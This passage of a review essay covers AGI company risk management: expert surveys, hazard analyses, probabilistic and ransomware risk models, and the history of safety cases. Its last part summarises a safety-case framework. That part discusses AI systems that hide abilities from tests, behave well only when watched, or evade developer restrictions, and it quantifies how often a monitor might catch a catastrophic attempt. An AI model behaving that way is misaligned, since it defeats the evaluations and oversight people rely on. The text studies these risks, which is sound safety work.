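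Two reviewers later evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions and publishes evaluations of research. Both rated it highly and considered it valuable for policy, although the second had a minor conflict of interest (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The first reviewer's main concerns were that the sample may have included too many safety-minded people and that agreement in the abstract is weak evidence of what would happen in practice (The Unjournal, 2025, *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*). The reviewer asked, for example, whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a release.

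The second reviewer noted that some of the statements described things AGI companies already did or planned to do, and that about half of the respondents worked at such companies. These respondents may have approved of practices because their employers followed them. This can't explain all of the support, since respondents also favored having a board risk committee, which the companies did not seem to have. But it is a good reason not to treat their employees' approval of existing practices as an independent endorsement.

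General statements can show whether experts object to an idea in principle, and for most items on this list, almost none did. That was useful to know in May 2023, when governments were starting to consider rules for these companies. But the reviewers are right that such statements hide disagreements that matter once a company has to act. Suppose one expert thinks a risk assessment should take two days, and another thinks it should take three months and include outsiders with the power to block the release. Both could strongly agree that companies should take "extensive measures" to assess risk, so the 98% agreement with that statement wouldn't help a manager choose between their plans.

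Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for reasons, so the survey also cannot show why some practices received less support. A respondent might have given internal audit a low rating because they thought audits were ineffective, cost too much, or were less urgent than other work at a young company, and each reason calls for a different response.

The paper's advice to companies went further than its data. It recommended that they seriously consider appointing a chief risk officer, creating a board risk committee and an internal audit team, and adopting enterprise risk management. There may be good arguments for all four, but enterprise risk management was among the least popular practices in the survey, and the second reviewer found it hard to see how the results led to the paper's conclusions about risk governance. In *New Survey*, a June 2023 summary for a wider audience, Schuett,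 Dreksler and colleagues described the support for many of the practices as "overwhelming". That is accurate for risk assessment before deployment but would be misleading for enterprise risk management, which 57% supported.

### The workshop

On 5 May, three days before the survey closed, Schuett and colleagues held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited. Twenty-one attended and discussed what was delaying the creation of best practices. The researchers also reminded attendees to fill in the survey, so some may have answered after hearing the discussion. Because the responses were anonymous, nobody can check whether the discussion affected their answers.

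The participants mentioned some difficulties the survey had left out. Companies might accept lower profits for more safety only if their competitors did the same, and some feared that a less responsible developer would get ahead. Cooperation could also break competition law. Liability was another obstacle, because a company that identifies and discloses a risk creates evidence that someone could use against it in court.

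This last problem affects every technique in the July review. A bow tie diagram that shows a missing control, or a Delphi panel's estimate that a catastrophe is fairly likely, could be awkward for a company to have on file, so a manager might keep the assessment vague or not commission it. Survey respondents could support risk assessment without saying how companies should deal with that.

The participants also listed open questions, including how to adapt existing frameworks such as NIST's to AGI companies, how to define thresholds and change them over time, and what AI auditors could learn from other industries. To make progress, they suggested binding regulation, outside auditors who check whether companies follow the agreed practices, and a detailed study of what companies were already doing.

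### A survey that asked for reasons

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues corrected some of these weaknesses in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They invited 303 experts to take a survey about 27 measures, and 76 completed it. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Only 7.9% worked in industry.

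For each measure, respondents said whether it would effectively reduce four types of risk named in the European Union's AI Act. They could explain their answers or mark a measure as not yet technically feasible. They also had to choose the ten measures that would work best together.

The two surveys cover several of the same practices in different wording. The 2024 figures are ranges because respondents answered separately for each type of risk.

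| Practice | 2023: companies should do this | 2024: this would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98% | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before deployment | 98% | 62–87% |
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% |
| Risk committee, risk officer and internal audit | 79–86%, as three items | 59–79%, in one item with other structures |

The lower figures for 2024 do not mean that experts had changed their minds, because a person can believe that a company should assess a risk and still doubt that the assessment will reduce it much. The ranking of the measures is more informative than the figures. Risk assessment and outside audits ranked near the top in both surveys, even though people from industry made up about half of the first sample and less than a tenth of the second. Their popularity therefore does not seem to depend on company staff approving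 of their own practices.

However, the second survey was not a fully independent check on the first. Uuk and colleagues included all 50 of the 2023 statements in the longer list from which they developed their measures. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers, and at least three people, including Anthony Barrett of the fault tree study, answered both surveys. The instructions also favored the measures, since respondents had to assume that the law required each one, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. Several respondents objected that these were big assumptions.

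The written comments are more useful than the percentages for deciding what to borrow from other industries. Some respondents supported incident reporting because it had worked in aviation. Many considered risk officers, committees and audit teams helpful, but one pointed out that people in finance had often gamed such structures or found them ineffective. Others said that conflicts of interest might bias a company's own risk assessment towards release. Uuk and colleagues concluded that experts rated internal measures lower when they lacked independent oversight.

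Several experts also doubted that anyone could forecast a model's abilities well enough to assess its risks before development. In the 2023 survey, 94% of respondents had agreed that companies should conduct such an assessment before training, but they had no opportunity to raise this difficulty. The same doubt applies to Koessler and Schuett's suggestion that companies use a Delphi panel to predict dangerous capabilities before training.

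### Safety cases in the 2024 survey

Unlike the 2023 survey, the 2024 one included safety cases. Uuk and colleagues asked whether sharing them would effectively reduce each of the four types of risk. About 7% of respondents considered this infeasible, the third-highest share for any measure, and it ranked relatively low both for effectiveness and when respondents chose ten measures. Some respondents thought it could make companies more accountable, especially if combined with outside audits. Others expected it to become a box-ticking exercise, or worried that companies would withhold important details by calling them proprietary.

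This result is hard to interpret. The paper's table describes "sharing safety cases" in the same words as another measure, disclosing how a company makes high-stakes decisions. That is probably a copying mistake, since some respondents commented on an exception for proprietary information that does not appear in the printed description, but readers cannot tell from the table what respondents were rating. The survey also ran around August 2024, two months before Buhl and colleagues published their proposal, so some experts may not have had a clear idea of what a safety case for AI would contain. And they were judging whether sharing a safety case would help, not whether a company should write one.

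### Surveys of research and risks

Later surveys have moved away from company practices. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) modeled *Expert Survey* on the 2023 survey but asked about technical research. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated some of 105 research areas for importance and for how much progress could be made in two years with $10 million. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This fits the strong support for such evaluations in 2023, but very few people rated each area. Only three rated the top area's importance, and four rated its potential for progress. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, so their results don't cover risk officers or audit teams.

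The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues was much larger, but its 272 experts rated risks instead of individual safety measures, so it doesn't show what they thought of safety cases or any other practice. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before, and if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a far lower threshold.

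The experts evidently thought safety measures could greatly reduce the risk but still leave a lot of it. They also gave most of the responsibility for reducing it to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify what the pragmatic efforts would be, and acknowledged that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured better risk assessments, and another a ban on certain models. A company could not use the fall from 21.5% to 12% to justify hiring a risk officer or running an STPA. It would need evidence of what happens when companies use these methods, and Uuk and colleagues had already called for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

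## Interviews and trials that tested the techniques on AI

In the summer of 2022, a year before Koessler and Schuett published their review, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies to learn what they thought of FMEA and STPA (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The interviewees worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination against a group of users. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

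### What practitioners made of FMEA and STPA

The interviewees defined risk in different ways. Some meant harm to users or society, and others meant a breach of human rights or of the company's published AI principles. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure, which slowed their work together.

Most assessments began with a list of possible harms compiled from earlier research, brainstorming and worst-case scenarios. Engineers also tested the models, for example by comparing how well they worked for different groups. Interviewees at four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews, though optional reviews covered only the teams that asked for them. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and people who found a risk sometimes had no power to get it fixed.

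The interviewer then spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten minutes discussing it. The examples were a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Interviewees liked the structure of both. FMEA resembled exercises some of them already did, but they thought it neglected the social setting in which people use a system. STPA covers more of that setting, but it was less familiar, and some expected its diagrams to oversimplify how people and AI systems interact.

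One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Others wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they tried it. Interviewees also asked how either method could deal with a model that has many uses or no defined use, such as a large language model. One researcher pointed out that a large model has no clear boundaries between its functions, so they are hard to list for an FMEA. Khlaaf later proposed assessing each intended use separately, in response to much the same difficulty.

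Fifteen minutes is too short to judge a method that can take months, and the interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether FMEA or STPA would find the important risks. Their accounts of their own jobs are better evidence. If a company ignores the results of a brainstorming session because it wants to launch a product, it will probably ignore an STPA as well.

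### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI had already tried a method from safety engineering on Codex, its language model that writes computer code. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company assessed the model for release to outside users.

The assessment of Codex began with tests of what it could do. Engineers who assess an aircraft already know roughly what it can do and how it might fail, but nobody knew this about Codex. In the tests, Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it did badly on programs that run several processes at once.

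The team then listed hazards from several sources, such as applications, security, law and the economy. It rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The ratings were mostly judgements, because there was often no data. Khlaaf and colleagues give three simplified examples:

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Main controls | Rating after controls |
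|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build a weapon or aerospace system | 1E | Limits on how much code users can generate and how complex it can be | 3E |
| Codex writes code that is biased against some groups | 2B | Rules on use, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds bugs to code that already has bugs | 2B | Security tools, training against harmful suggestions | 2C |

A rating of 2B means the company must stop and fix the problem immediately. At 2C, senior managers decide whether to accept the risk. The controls therefore made a practical difference in the last two rows, but not in the first, where both 1E and 3E are acceptable after a management review.

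The change from 1E to 3E is also odd. Limiting how much code people can generate should make it less likely that someone builds a weapon with Codex, but it would not make the weapon less deadly. The likelihood was already in the lowest band, so the table could not show a further reduction. A company that uses a risk matrix for AI catastrophes could easily have the same problem.

The "improbable" rating depended on Codex's limited abilities. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and proposed continuous evaluation to check whether it did. Their paper shows that an AI company could carry out a hazard analysis informed by tests of a model's abilities. But they did not report how much staff time the analysis took or compare its results with those of another method.

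### A trial of STPA from public documents

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published outline of safeguards for an AI agent working inside a company, and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the outline had not made explicit. The comparison is weak because the outline was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius did not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The system was hypothetical, and Mylius called for a trial on a real one with information from its developers.

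Mylius disputed STPA's reputation for being slow and expensive. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used it to study the reliability of an online service unrelated to AI. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. The trial was inexpensive for a large company and suggests that STPA can work in a software business. However, John Thomas co-wrote both the STPA handbook and the account of Google's trial, and engineers often overestimate how clearly they would have seen a problem in advance.

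Mylius suggested that an AI company start with a similar trial. One or two employees would choose a single threat, learn the method over a few weeks and ask colleagues how the system works. They would then compare their findings with the hazards the company already knew about and record how much time they had spent. This would provide much of the evidence the interviewees wanted, with little effort.

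STPA does not produce probabilities. Mylius considered this reasonable for frontier AI, because numerical methods can fail when an event has no precedent. Other researchers have tried to estimate such risks anyway.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to general-purpose AI systems. Engineers in those industries trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each sequence is. The AI version comes with a spreadsheet that guides a team through the assessment.

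The team goes through a long list covering the system's abilities, specialist knowledge and means of affecting the world, as well as the parts of society it could harm. For each item, the team asks what could go wrong if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. The team then traces a path to harm, working forwards with event trees or fishbone diagrams and backwards with fault trees.

Next, the team estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 2% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 10% chance that the misuse causes serious harm. The chance of serious harm is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

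Wisakanto and colleagues consider exact probabilities too precise for events without precedent, so they use nine broad likelihood bands and six levels of severity. A risk matrix converts each combination of the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 2%, but multiplying the estimates for several steps also multiplies their uncertainty. If a team can only place the probability of each of three steps within a tenfold range, the combined probability could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

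If assessors disagree, they compare their reasons in a process adapted from the Delphi technique and keep the highest estimate that remains. The summary also shows the highest risk level in each category instead of an average, so many mild risks don't lower the rating of a category that contains a severe one. One drawback is that ten moderate risks get the same headline rating as one, although a separate table counts them. Another is that a larger team will tend to report a higher risk because it has more estimates to choose from.

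Teams can choose a quick or a detailed assessment, depending on their time and expertise. The spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Reviewers from high-risk industries liked how it split up complicated scenarios and recorded assumptions, but wanted exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates. This feedback suggests that people find the method sensible, but it cannot show whether two teams would give the same AI system the same rating.

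### A ransomware model from inputs to estimate

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk in dollars in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimated how much more damage attackers could do with AI. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

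One model covers criminals who attack small businesses with ransomware. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal and encrypt the victim's files, and demand money. The model's four main inputs are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

Murray and colleagues first estimated these inputs assuming AI gives attackers no real help, using data from police, government agencies and security companies. Experts then estimated how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test problems. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities.

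The figures below are made up to show how the calculation works:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 | 29% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 24 | × 1.2 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 9% | × 1.8 | 42% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 | 16% |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$81 million** | **× 4.05** | **100%** |

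The attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of the steps. Suppose the criminals have a 20% chance of breaking in, then a 50% chance of spreading through the network, then a 50% chance of encrypting the files. The attack has a 5% chance of success. If AI raises the first two chances to 30% and 60%, the chance of success rises to 9%.

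The expected damage quadruples, although no single input doubles, because the changes multiply. To measure each input's contribution, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the changes. The chance of success contributes log 1.8 ÷ log 4.05, or 42%. Errors also multiply, so if the experts overestimated each of the four inputs with AI by 25%, the expected damage would be about 2.4 times too high.

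The real model uses ranges instead of single figures. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer turns these answers into probability distributions. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage.

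The upper end of a range can have a large effect on the average. For quantities such as damage, the average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the most likely damage is $200,000 and the range runs from $100,000 to $1.5 million, the average is $400,000. If the highest value is only $300,000 and the other two stay the same, the average falls to $200,000.

Murray and colleagues represent all this as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which others. A user can enter a different test score for the AI system and see how the expected damage changes.

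### Human experts and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware model, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 sets of estimates. They did this twice, with a discussion in between. Because the process can take weeks or months, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds for the other eight models. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

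Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. It is unclear which group was closer to the truth.

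The human experts made some strange estimates too. One gave a figure a third the size of the starting value, which they seem to have overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell in the other two, which covered espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. It fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder the attackers. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, which lowers the average, as in the damage example above. The fall is therefore partly a product of the method and not good evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

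Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures for decisions, but published them so that critics could say where they disagreed. This is an advantage of figures over words such as "high risk". Someone who thinks $81 million is too much can point to the 9% chance of success, and then to the step that makes that chance too high.

### How the review's choices held up

Several of these studies used methods that Koessler and Schuett rejected or only partly accepted. Wisakanto and colleagues used fault trees and event trees. Murray and colleagues relied on Monte Carlo simulation. They also used the AND gate of a fault tree for attacks in which a criminal needs several techniques, and the OR gate for attacks in which the criminal can choose among them. In the Codex paper, Khlaaf and colleagues recommended using the "as low as reasonably practicable" test to choose controls.

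Murray and colleagues rejected full attack trees, the cybersecurity version of fault trees, because they found them too detailed. A tree for one computer network would not represent others, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers. Koessler and Schuett had feared instead that the trees would be too simple.

Some of Koessler and Schuett's other concerns proved justified. They worried that trees would miss how events influence each other, and the cyberattack models leave out how defenders would respond. A company that sees more attacks will probably spend more on security, so the estimates could be too high. They also warned that Monte Carlo simulation tends to underestimate rare disasters. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that their experts estimated average damage, which captures extreme losses poorly, and suggested modelling those losses separately.

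The methods the review favoured also had mixed results. The ransomware study shows that a company can use a Delphi-style process to produce detailed estimates, but that most experts may decline to take part. Google's experience with STPA is a reason to question the low grade that Koessler and Schuett gave it, partly because of its complexity, but one trial on a hypothetical AI system is not enough to justify a higher grade.

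### Fair comparisons and real incidents

Khlaaf, Mylius, Murray and their colleagues did not have separate teams study the same AI system with different methods. A fairer test would give two equally experienced teams the same documents and number of days. One could use STPA and the other bow tie analysis or ordinary brainstorming. Reviewers would then judge how serious each hazard was without knowing which team had found it. This would cost a company little more than the trial Mylius proposed, because it would need only one extra team.

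Checking estimates against real events is harder, even for common events like cyberattacks, because criminals rarely publish their failures and companies often conceal that they were attacked. Researchers could instead run experiments in which some testers attack a system with AI help and others without it. Murray and colleagues considered such experiments the ideal, but noted that they are expensive, unrealistic for state espionage and impossible for AI systems that do not exist yet.

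*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how analysts can use Bayesian methods to revise an expert's judgement after a new test. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. A test detects the ability in 80% of models that have it, but wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. A positive result would raise the chance to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%, and a negative result would lower it to about 5%.

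The same paper warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. An expert who had just read about such an attack might have started at 50% instead of 20%, and a positive test would have raised that estimate to 89%. More tests would bring the two estimates closer together, unless the tests all shared the same flaw.

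## Where the safety case appears in the 2023 texts

The terms "safety case" and "assurance case" appear nowhere in the July 2023 review. Koessler and Schuett did not include safety cases among their ten techniques or among the 35 they gave reasons for rejecting. Schuett and colleagues also left them out of the survey's 50 statements. When asked for missing practices, respondents suggested another 50, but none suggested safety cases.

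Nothing in either 2023 work suggests disapproval of safety cases, and in October 2024 Buhl and colleagues, including Koessler and Schuett, urged developers to begin producing and sharing them. The omission therefore needs another explanation.

### Who used the term

Khlaaf, the engineer who had criticised AI researchers for borrowing hardware techniques, used the term "safety case" twice in her March 2023 paper. She explained it in later comments to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, which had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable.

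| Text | Date | Mentions of safety or assurance cases |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf's paper on risk assessment | March 2023 | One in the text, one in the title of a cited work |
| Survey by Schuett and colleagues | May 2023 | None in the statements or suggested practices |
| Khlaaf's comments to NTIA | June 2023 or later | Eight, seven of them in a single answer |
| Review by Koessler and Schuett | July 2023 | None |

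Khlaaf's March paper mentions safety cases in the same sentence as STPA. Koessler and Schuett cited the paper in favour of STPA, so they had a source that recommended both. But the paper is 30 pages long and mentions safety cases only once, so the mention is easy to miss.

The safety case is much more prominent in Khlaaf's comments to NTIA, *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, which define it as a "documented body of evidence that provides a convincing and valid argument" for a main claim, such as that a self-driving car is safe. Makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, must submit one to the US Food and Drug Administration. For software, the developer usually first shows that it designed and built the product well, partly by following published standards, and then someone independent examines the product.

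Khlaaf also objected to NTIA's description of an audit as a check of performance against accepted benchmarks. She thought auditors should check claims and treat benchmark results as evidence. For instance, a model's score on a chemistry test means little for safety until someone claims that the model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent and explains why the score supports the claim.

Khlaaf considered the safety case process too rigorous for AI applications that are not mission-critical, and wanted AI rules to follow each sector's existing practice. As in her March paper, she wanted each assessment to start from a defined use. She did not outline what a safety case for a general-purpose model would contain.

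Safety cases were already an established idea for some kinds of AI. Khlaaf referred NTIA to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and to a 2019 article on assuring machine learning that she had written with Robin Bloomfield and others. Work on safety cases for frontier AI came later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which criticises how AI researchers have understood safety cases, describes the proposal by Buhl and colleagues as an example of initial research in the area.

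### The closest statements in the survey

Although the survey left out safety cases, four of its statements each covered part of one:

| Practice | Part of a safety case it covers | What it leaves out | Agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the results of internal risk assessments | The company justifies accepting the remaining risks | What counts as a justification | 86.5% of 37 | 1.43 |
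| No open-sourcing of powerful models unless the company can demonstrate that it is safe enough | The company has to prove safety first | Every other kind of release | 84.3% of 51 | 1.25 |
| Publishing views about AGI risk | The company states how much risk it is willing to take | Whether a particular model stays within that level | 86.3% of 51 | 1.37 |
| Outside audits of models before deployment | An outsider checks the model | Any argument for the outsider to check | 98.0% of 51 | 1.80 |

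The first of these, number 22 on the survey's list, comes closest. Only one of the 37 people who answered it disagreed. Respondents from AGI companies gave it a mean score of 1.65, compared with 1.17 for the 12 respondents from academia and civil society. The groups are too small for that difference to mean much, but the responses show no sign that company staff disliked the idea of justifying the risks they accept.

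They may have found it easy to support because it requires so little. A company could withhold anything proprietary or dangerous, and it could write that it accepts the remaining risk because the model will speed up medical research and a rival will soon release something similar. That might be a good reason to release the model, but a safety case would have to provide evidence that the risk is low.

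Statement 37 is stricter because it requires a company to demonstrate safety before open-sourcing a model. If a company offers a powerful model through its own website, the survey's statements would have it assess the risks, commission an audit and publish a summary. If it lets anyone download the model, it would also have to show that this is safe enough. With a safety case, the company would have to make that argument for either kind of release.

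Seven of the 51 respondents disagreed with item 37, one of the highest rates of disagreement in the survey. It is unclear whether they objected to the burden of proof or favoured open models. In the paper, the researchers changed the item's title from "No open-sourcing" to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misconceptions.

Some of the practices respondents added also resemble a safety case. One respondent wanted companies to publish an annual report on the predicted and actual impacts of their work, with the evidence and assumptions behind it. That would make a company's reasoning easier to check, but an annual report could come out months after a release. Another suggested system cards, documents that describe an AI system and how its developer tested it.

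Participants in the workshop held alongside the survey proposed research into what an ideal system card would contain. They also asked how to test "in a falsifiable way" whether an AI system is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Anyone writing a safety case for a highly capable model would face the same problem, because a reviewer can do little to check a claim that no test result could contradict.

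### Questions the review left open

Koessler and Schuett ended their review with questions for further research. They asked how much risk a company should accept, how it could improve its safety culture, how it should document and report its risk assessments, and whether and how to share the results with researchers, auditors or governments. They also asked how AGI companies could apply general frameworks, such as NIST's and the international AI guidance ISO/IEC 23894.

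A safety case is written to persuade a reviewer, so it would help with documenting and sharing. For documentation, Koessler and Schuett mentioned risk registers, which are the traditional tool, and documents developed for AI, such as model cards and system cards. An entry in a risk register might record that users could get around a model's safeguards, that the likelihood is medium, and that the control is automatic monitoring. An auditor would learn what the company worries about, but not why it believes the monitoring is good enough.

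On sharing, Koessler and Schuett referred readers to two other 2023 papers, one by Toby Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating models for extreme risks and one by Markus Anderljung and colleagues on regulating frontier AI.

Koessler and Schuett also warned that a risk assessment is only valuable if it affects decisions, and that carrying one out may be easier and cheaper than acting on the results. They wrote that companies must set up structures and processes to make sure assessments affect decisions, but did not specify which. A safety case can do this if nobody may release a model until a reviewer has accepted the argument. A similar rule has applied to British offshore installations since 1995. But if managers have already chosen the release date, staff may write whatever argument supports it.

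A company would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable before it could argue that a model is safe enough. Koessler and Schuett considered the standard that British offshore operators must meet and rejected it as a technique, but they did not mention the safety case, in which operators show that they meet that standard.

### A technique or an argument?

The simplest explanation for why the review doesn't mention safety cases is that Koessler and Schuett were looking for ways to assess risk, whereas a safety case is a way to argue from the results. Their appendix sorts the rejected techniques into five groups: gathering opinions, identifying risks, analysing causes and likelihood, analysing controls, and evaluating risks. None of these groups is for presenting a conclusion to someone who has to approve it. The British guidance for airports also distinguishes between assessing risk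 and arguing from the results.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The review covered deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which a safety case also requires. Khlaaf had also called safety cases a technique. And Koessler and Schuett did discuss reporting, naming several kinds of document.

Safety cases were probably easier to miss because they are not in the IEC catalogue, but STPA is not in it either and is still on the review's list. The review gives reasons for only some of its rejections, so safety cases may also have been considered and dropped without mention.

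The same distinction came up later in an online discussion of Wehner's post *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* A risk engineer with ten years' experience in oil and gas asked why safety cases had become so popular in AI safety when the international catalogue lists so many other techniques. The engineer suspected people liked them because they consist of text, are easy to understand, and do not require concepts such as hazards and consequences.

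One person replied that almost nothing in the catalogue tries to solve the same problem as a safety case; brainstorming, for example, obviously doesn't. Wehner called the safety case a "meta-framework" that can use the results of other techniques as evidence, such as estimates from a Delphi panel. The engineer accepted that this might be right, and added that a safety case would then be only as good as its evidence, which depends on choosing suitable techniques and applying them well.

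Wehner gave three reasons for the popularity of safety cases:

- They allow many kinds of evidence and reasoning.
- They aim to show that the overall risk is low, which most other techniques do not.
- Other techniques may require a better understanding of the system and its surroundings than anyone has of advanced AI. Wehner was less sure of this one.

The engineer agreed with the first and third reasons but disputed the second. Safety engineers routinely estimate overall risk, for example to show that the chance of a death is below one in 10,000 and that reducing it further would be impractical. Several techniques in the catalogue, including Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks, produce such numbers.

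The engineer was right about that. A safety case can include such a number, but another technique has to be used to calculate it. The safety case adds an explanation of why a reviewer should believe it. If a company estimates a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster from tests of its model, it would also have to argue that the model did not recognise the tests and change its behaviour.

Wehner's third reason is weaker than the engineer's agreement suggests, because poor understanding of a system makes a convincing safety case harder to write, just as it makes a fault tree harder to draw. A reviewer who presumes that the system is unsafe should reject the argument wherever the team cannot explain how the system will behave. The team can still start writing a safety case for a system it barely understands, which may well make the method attractive.

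The engineer had never heard of safety cases while working in oil and gas, where Britain made them compulsory after Piper Alpha. It is unclear from the discussion where the engineer had worked, and practice differs between countries. Still, if a risk professional in that industry could go ten years without hearing of safety cases, it is not surprising that many AI researchers did not know about them in 2023.

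### Why the survey missed them too

The survey by Schuett and colleagues does not mention safety cases. The difference between assessing risk and arguing that a system is safe cannot explain the omission, because they asked about much more than risk assessment, including what companies should publish and who should audit them. They also left out details of how to carry out each practice, but that does not explain the omission well either, because some of their statements were quite specific. One was that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and deploying models.

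A more likely reason is that Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from company practice, published proposals and their own contacts. In spring 2023 the companies had not published their first safety frameworks, so the researchers could have included a practice from the offshore industry only if they or their contacts already knew about it.

Respondents could have suggested safety cases themselves, but none did. The sample leaned towards AI specialists, and safety engineers would have been more likely to suggest them. The absence of safety cases is weak evidence about what respondents thought of them, because 48 of the 50 suggestions came from only one person each.

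Schuett and colleagues thanked Joshua Clymer for suggestions on the survey. He went on to lead another early paper on safety cases for AI in 2024. Some of the people who would develop the idea were therefore already in contact in spring 2023, even though the survey's list did not include safety cases.

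## How the 2024 safety case proposals drew on the reviews

In March 2024, ten months after the survey, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) published *Safety Cases*, a detailed proposal for how a developer could show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In the introduction, they cited both 2023 works as calls for developers to provide evidence of safety, but objected that nobody had spelled out what that evidence should look like.

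### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The owner of the diamond could have four reasons not to worry, and each corresponds to a type of safety argument:

| Argument | The robber | The AI system | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | Could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The tests may have missed an ability |
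| Control | Is in jail | Could not cause one under the developer's restrictions | Users or the system may get around the restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Would not cause one even if it could | The system may behave well only during tests |
| Deference | Cannot reach the diamond, according to the head of the security service | Is safe, according to credible AI advisers | The advisers may be wrong or dishonest |

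To make an inability argument, a red team lists the ways a user or the system itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. For instance, the team can ask a model basic questions about how people develop biological weapons instead of asking it to develop one. If the model fails, engineers train it further on human demonstrations and test it again, in case it was hiding an ability or the team hadn't found the right prompt. The argument is stronger if the model also fails at much easier versions of the tasks, because users may later find ways to improve its performance.

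Inability arguments will stop working if models keep improving. Clymer and colleagues thought that a system able to automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers would then have to rely on control arguments, and later on trustworthiness and deference arguments, which are harder to justify.

A developer can quantify a control argument. Suppose the developer will shut down all its AI systems as soon as it catches one attempting something catastrophic, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 19% chance of alerting the developer and an 80% chance of failing unnoticed. An attempt that fails unnoticed leads to another, so the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.19), or 5%. If there is a 10% chance that the systems will make any attempt, the total risk is 0.5%. That is five times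 the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable limit.

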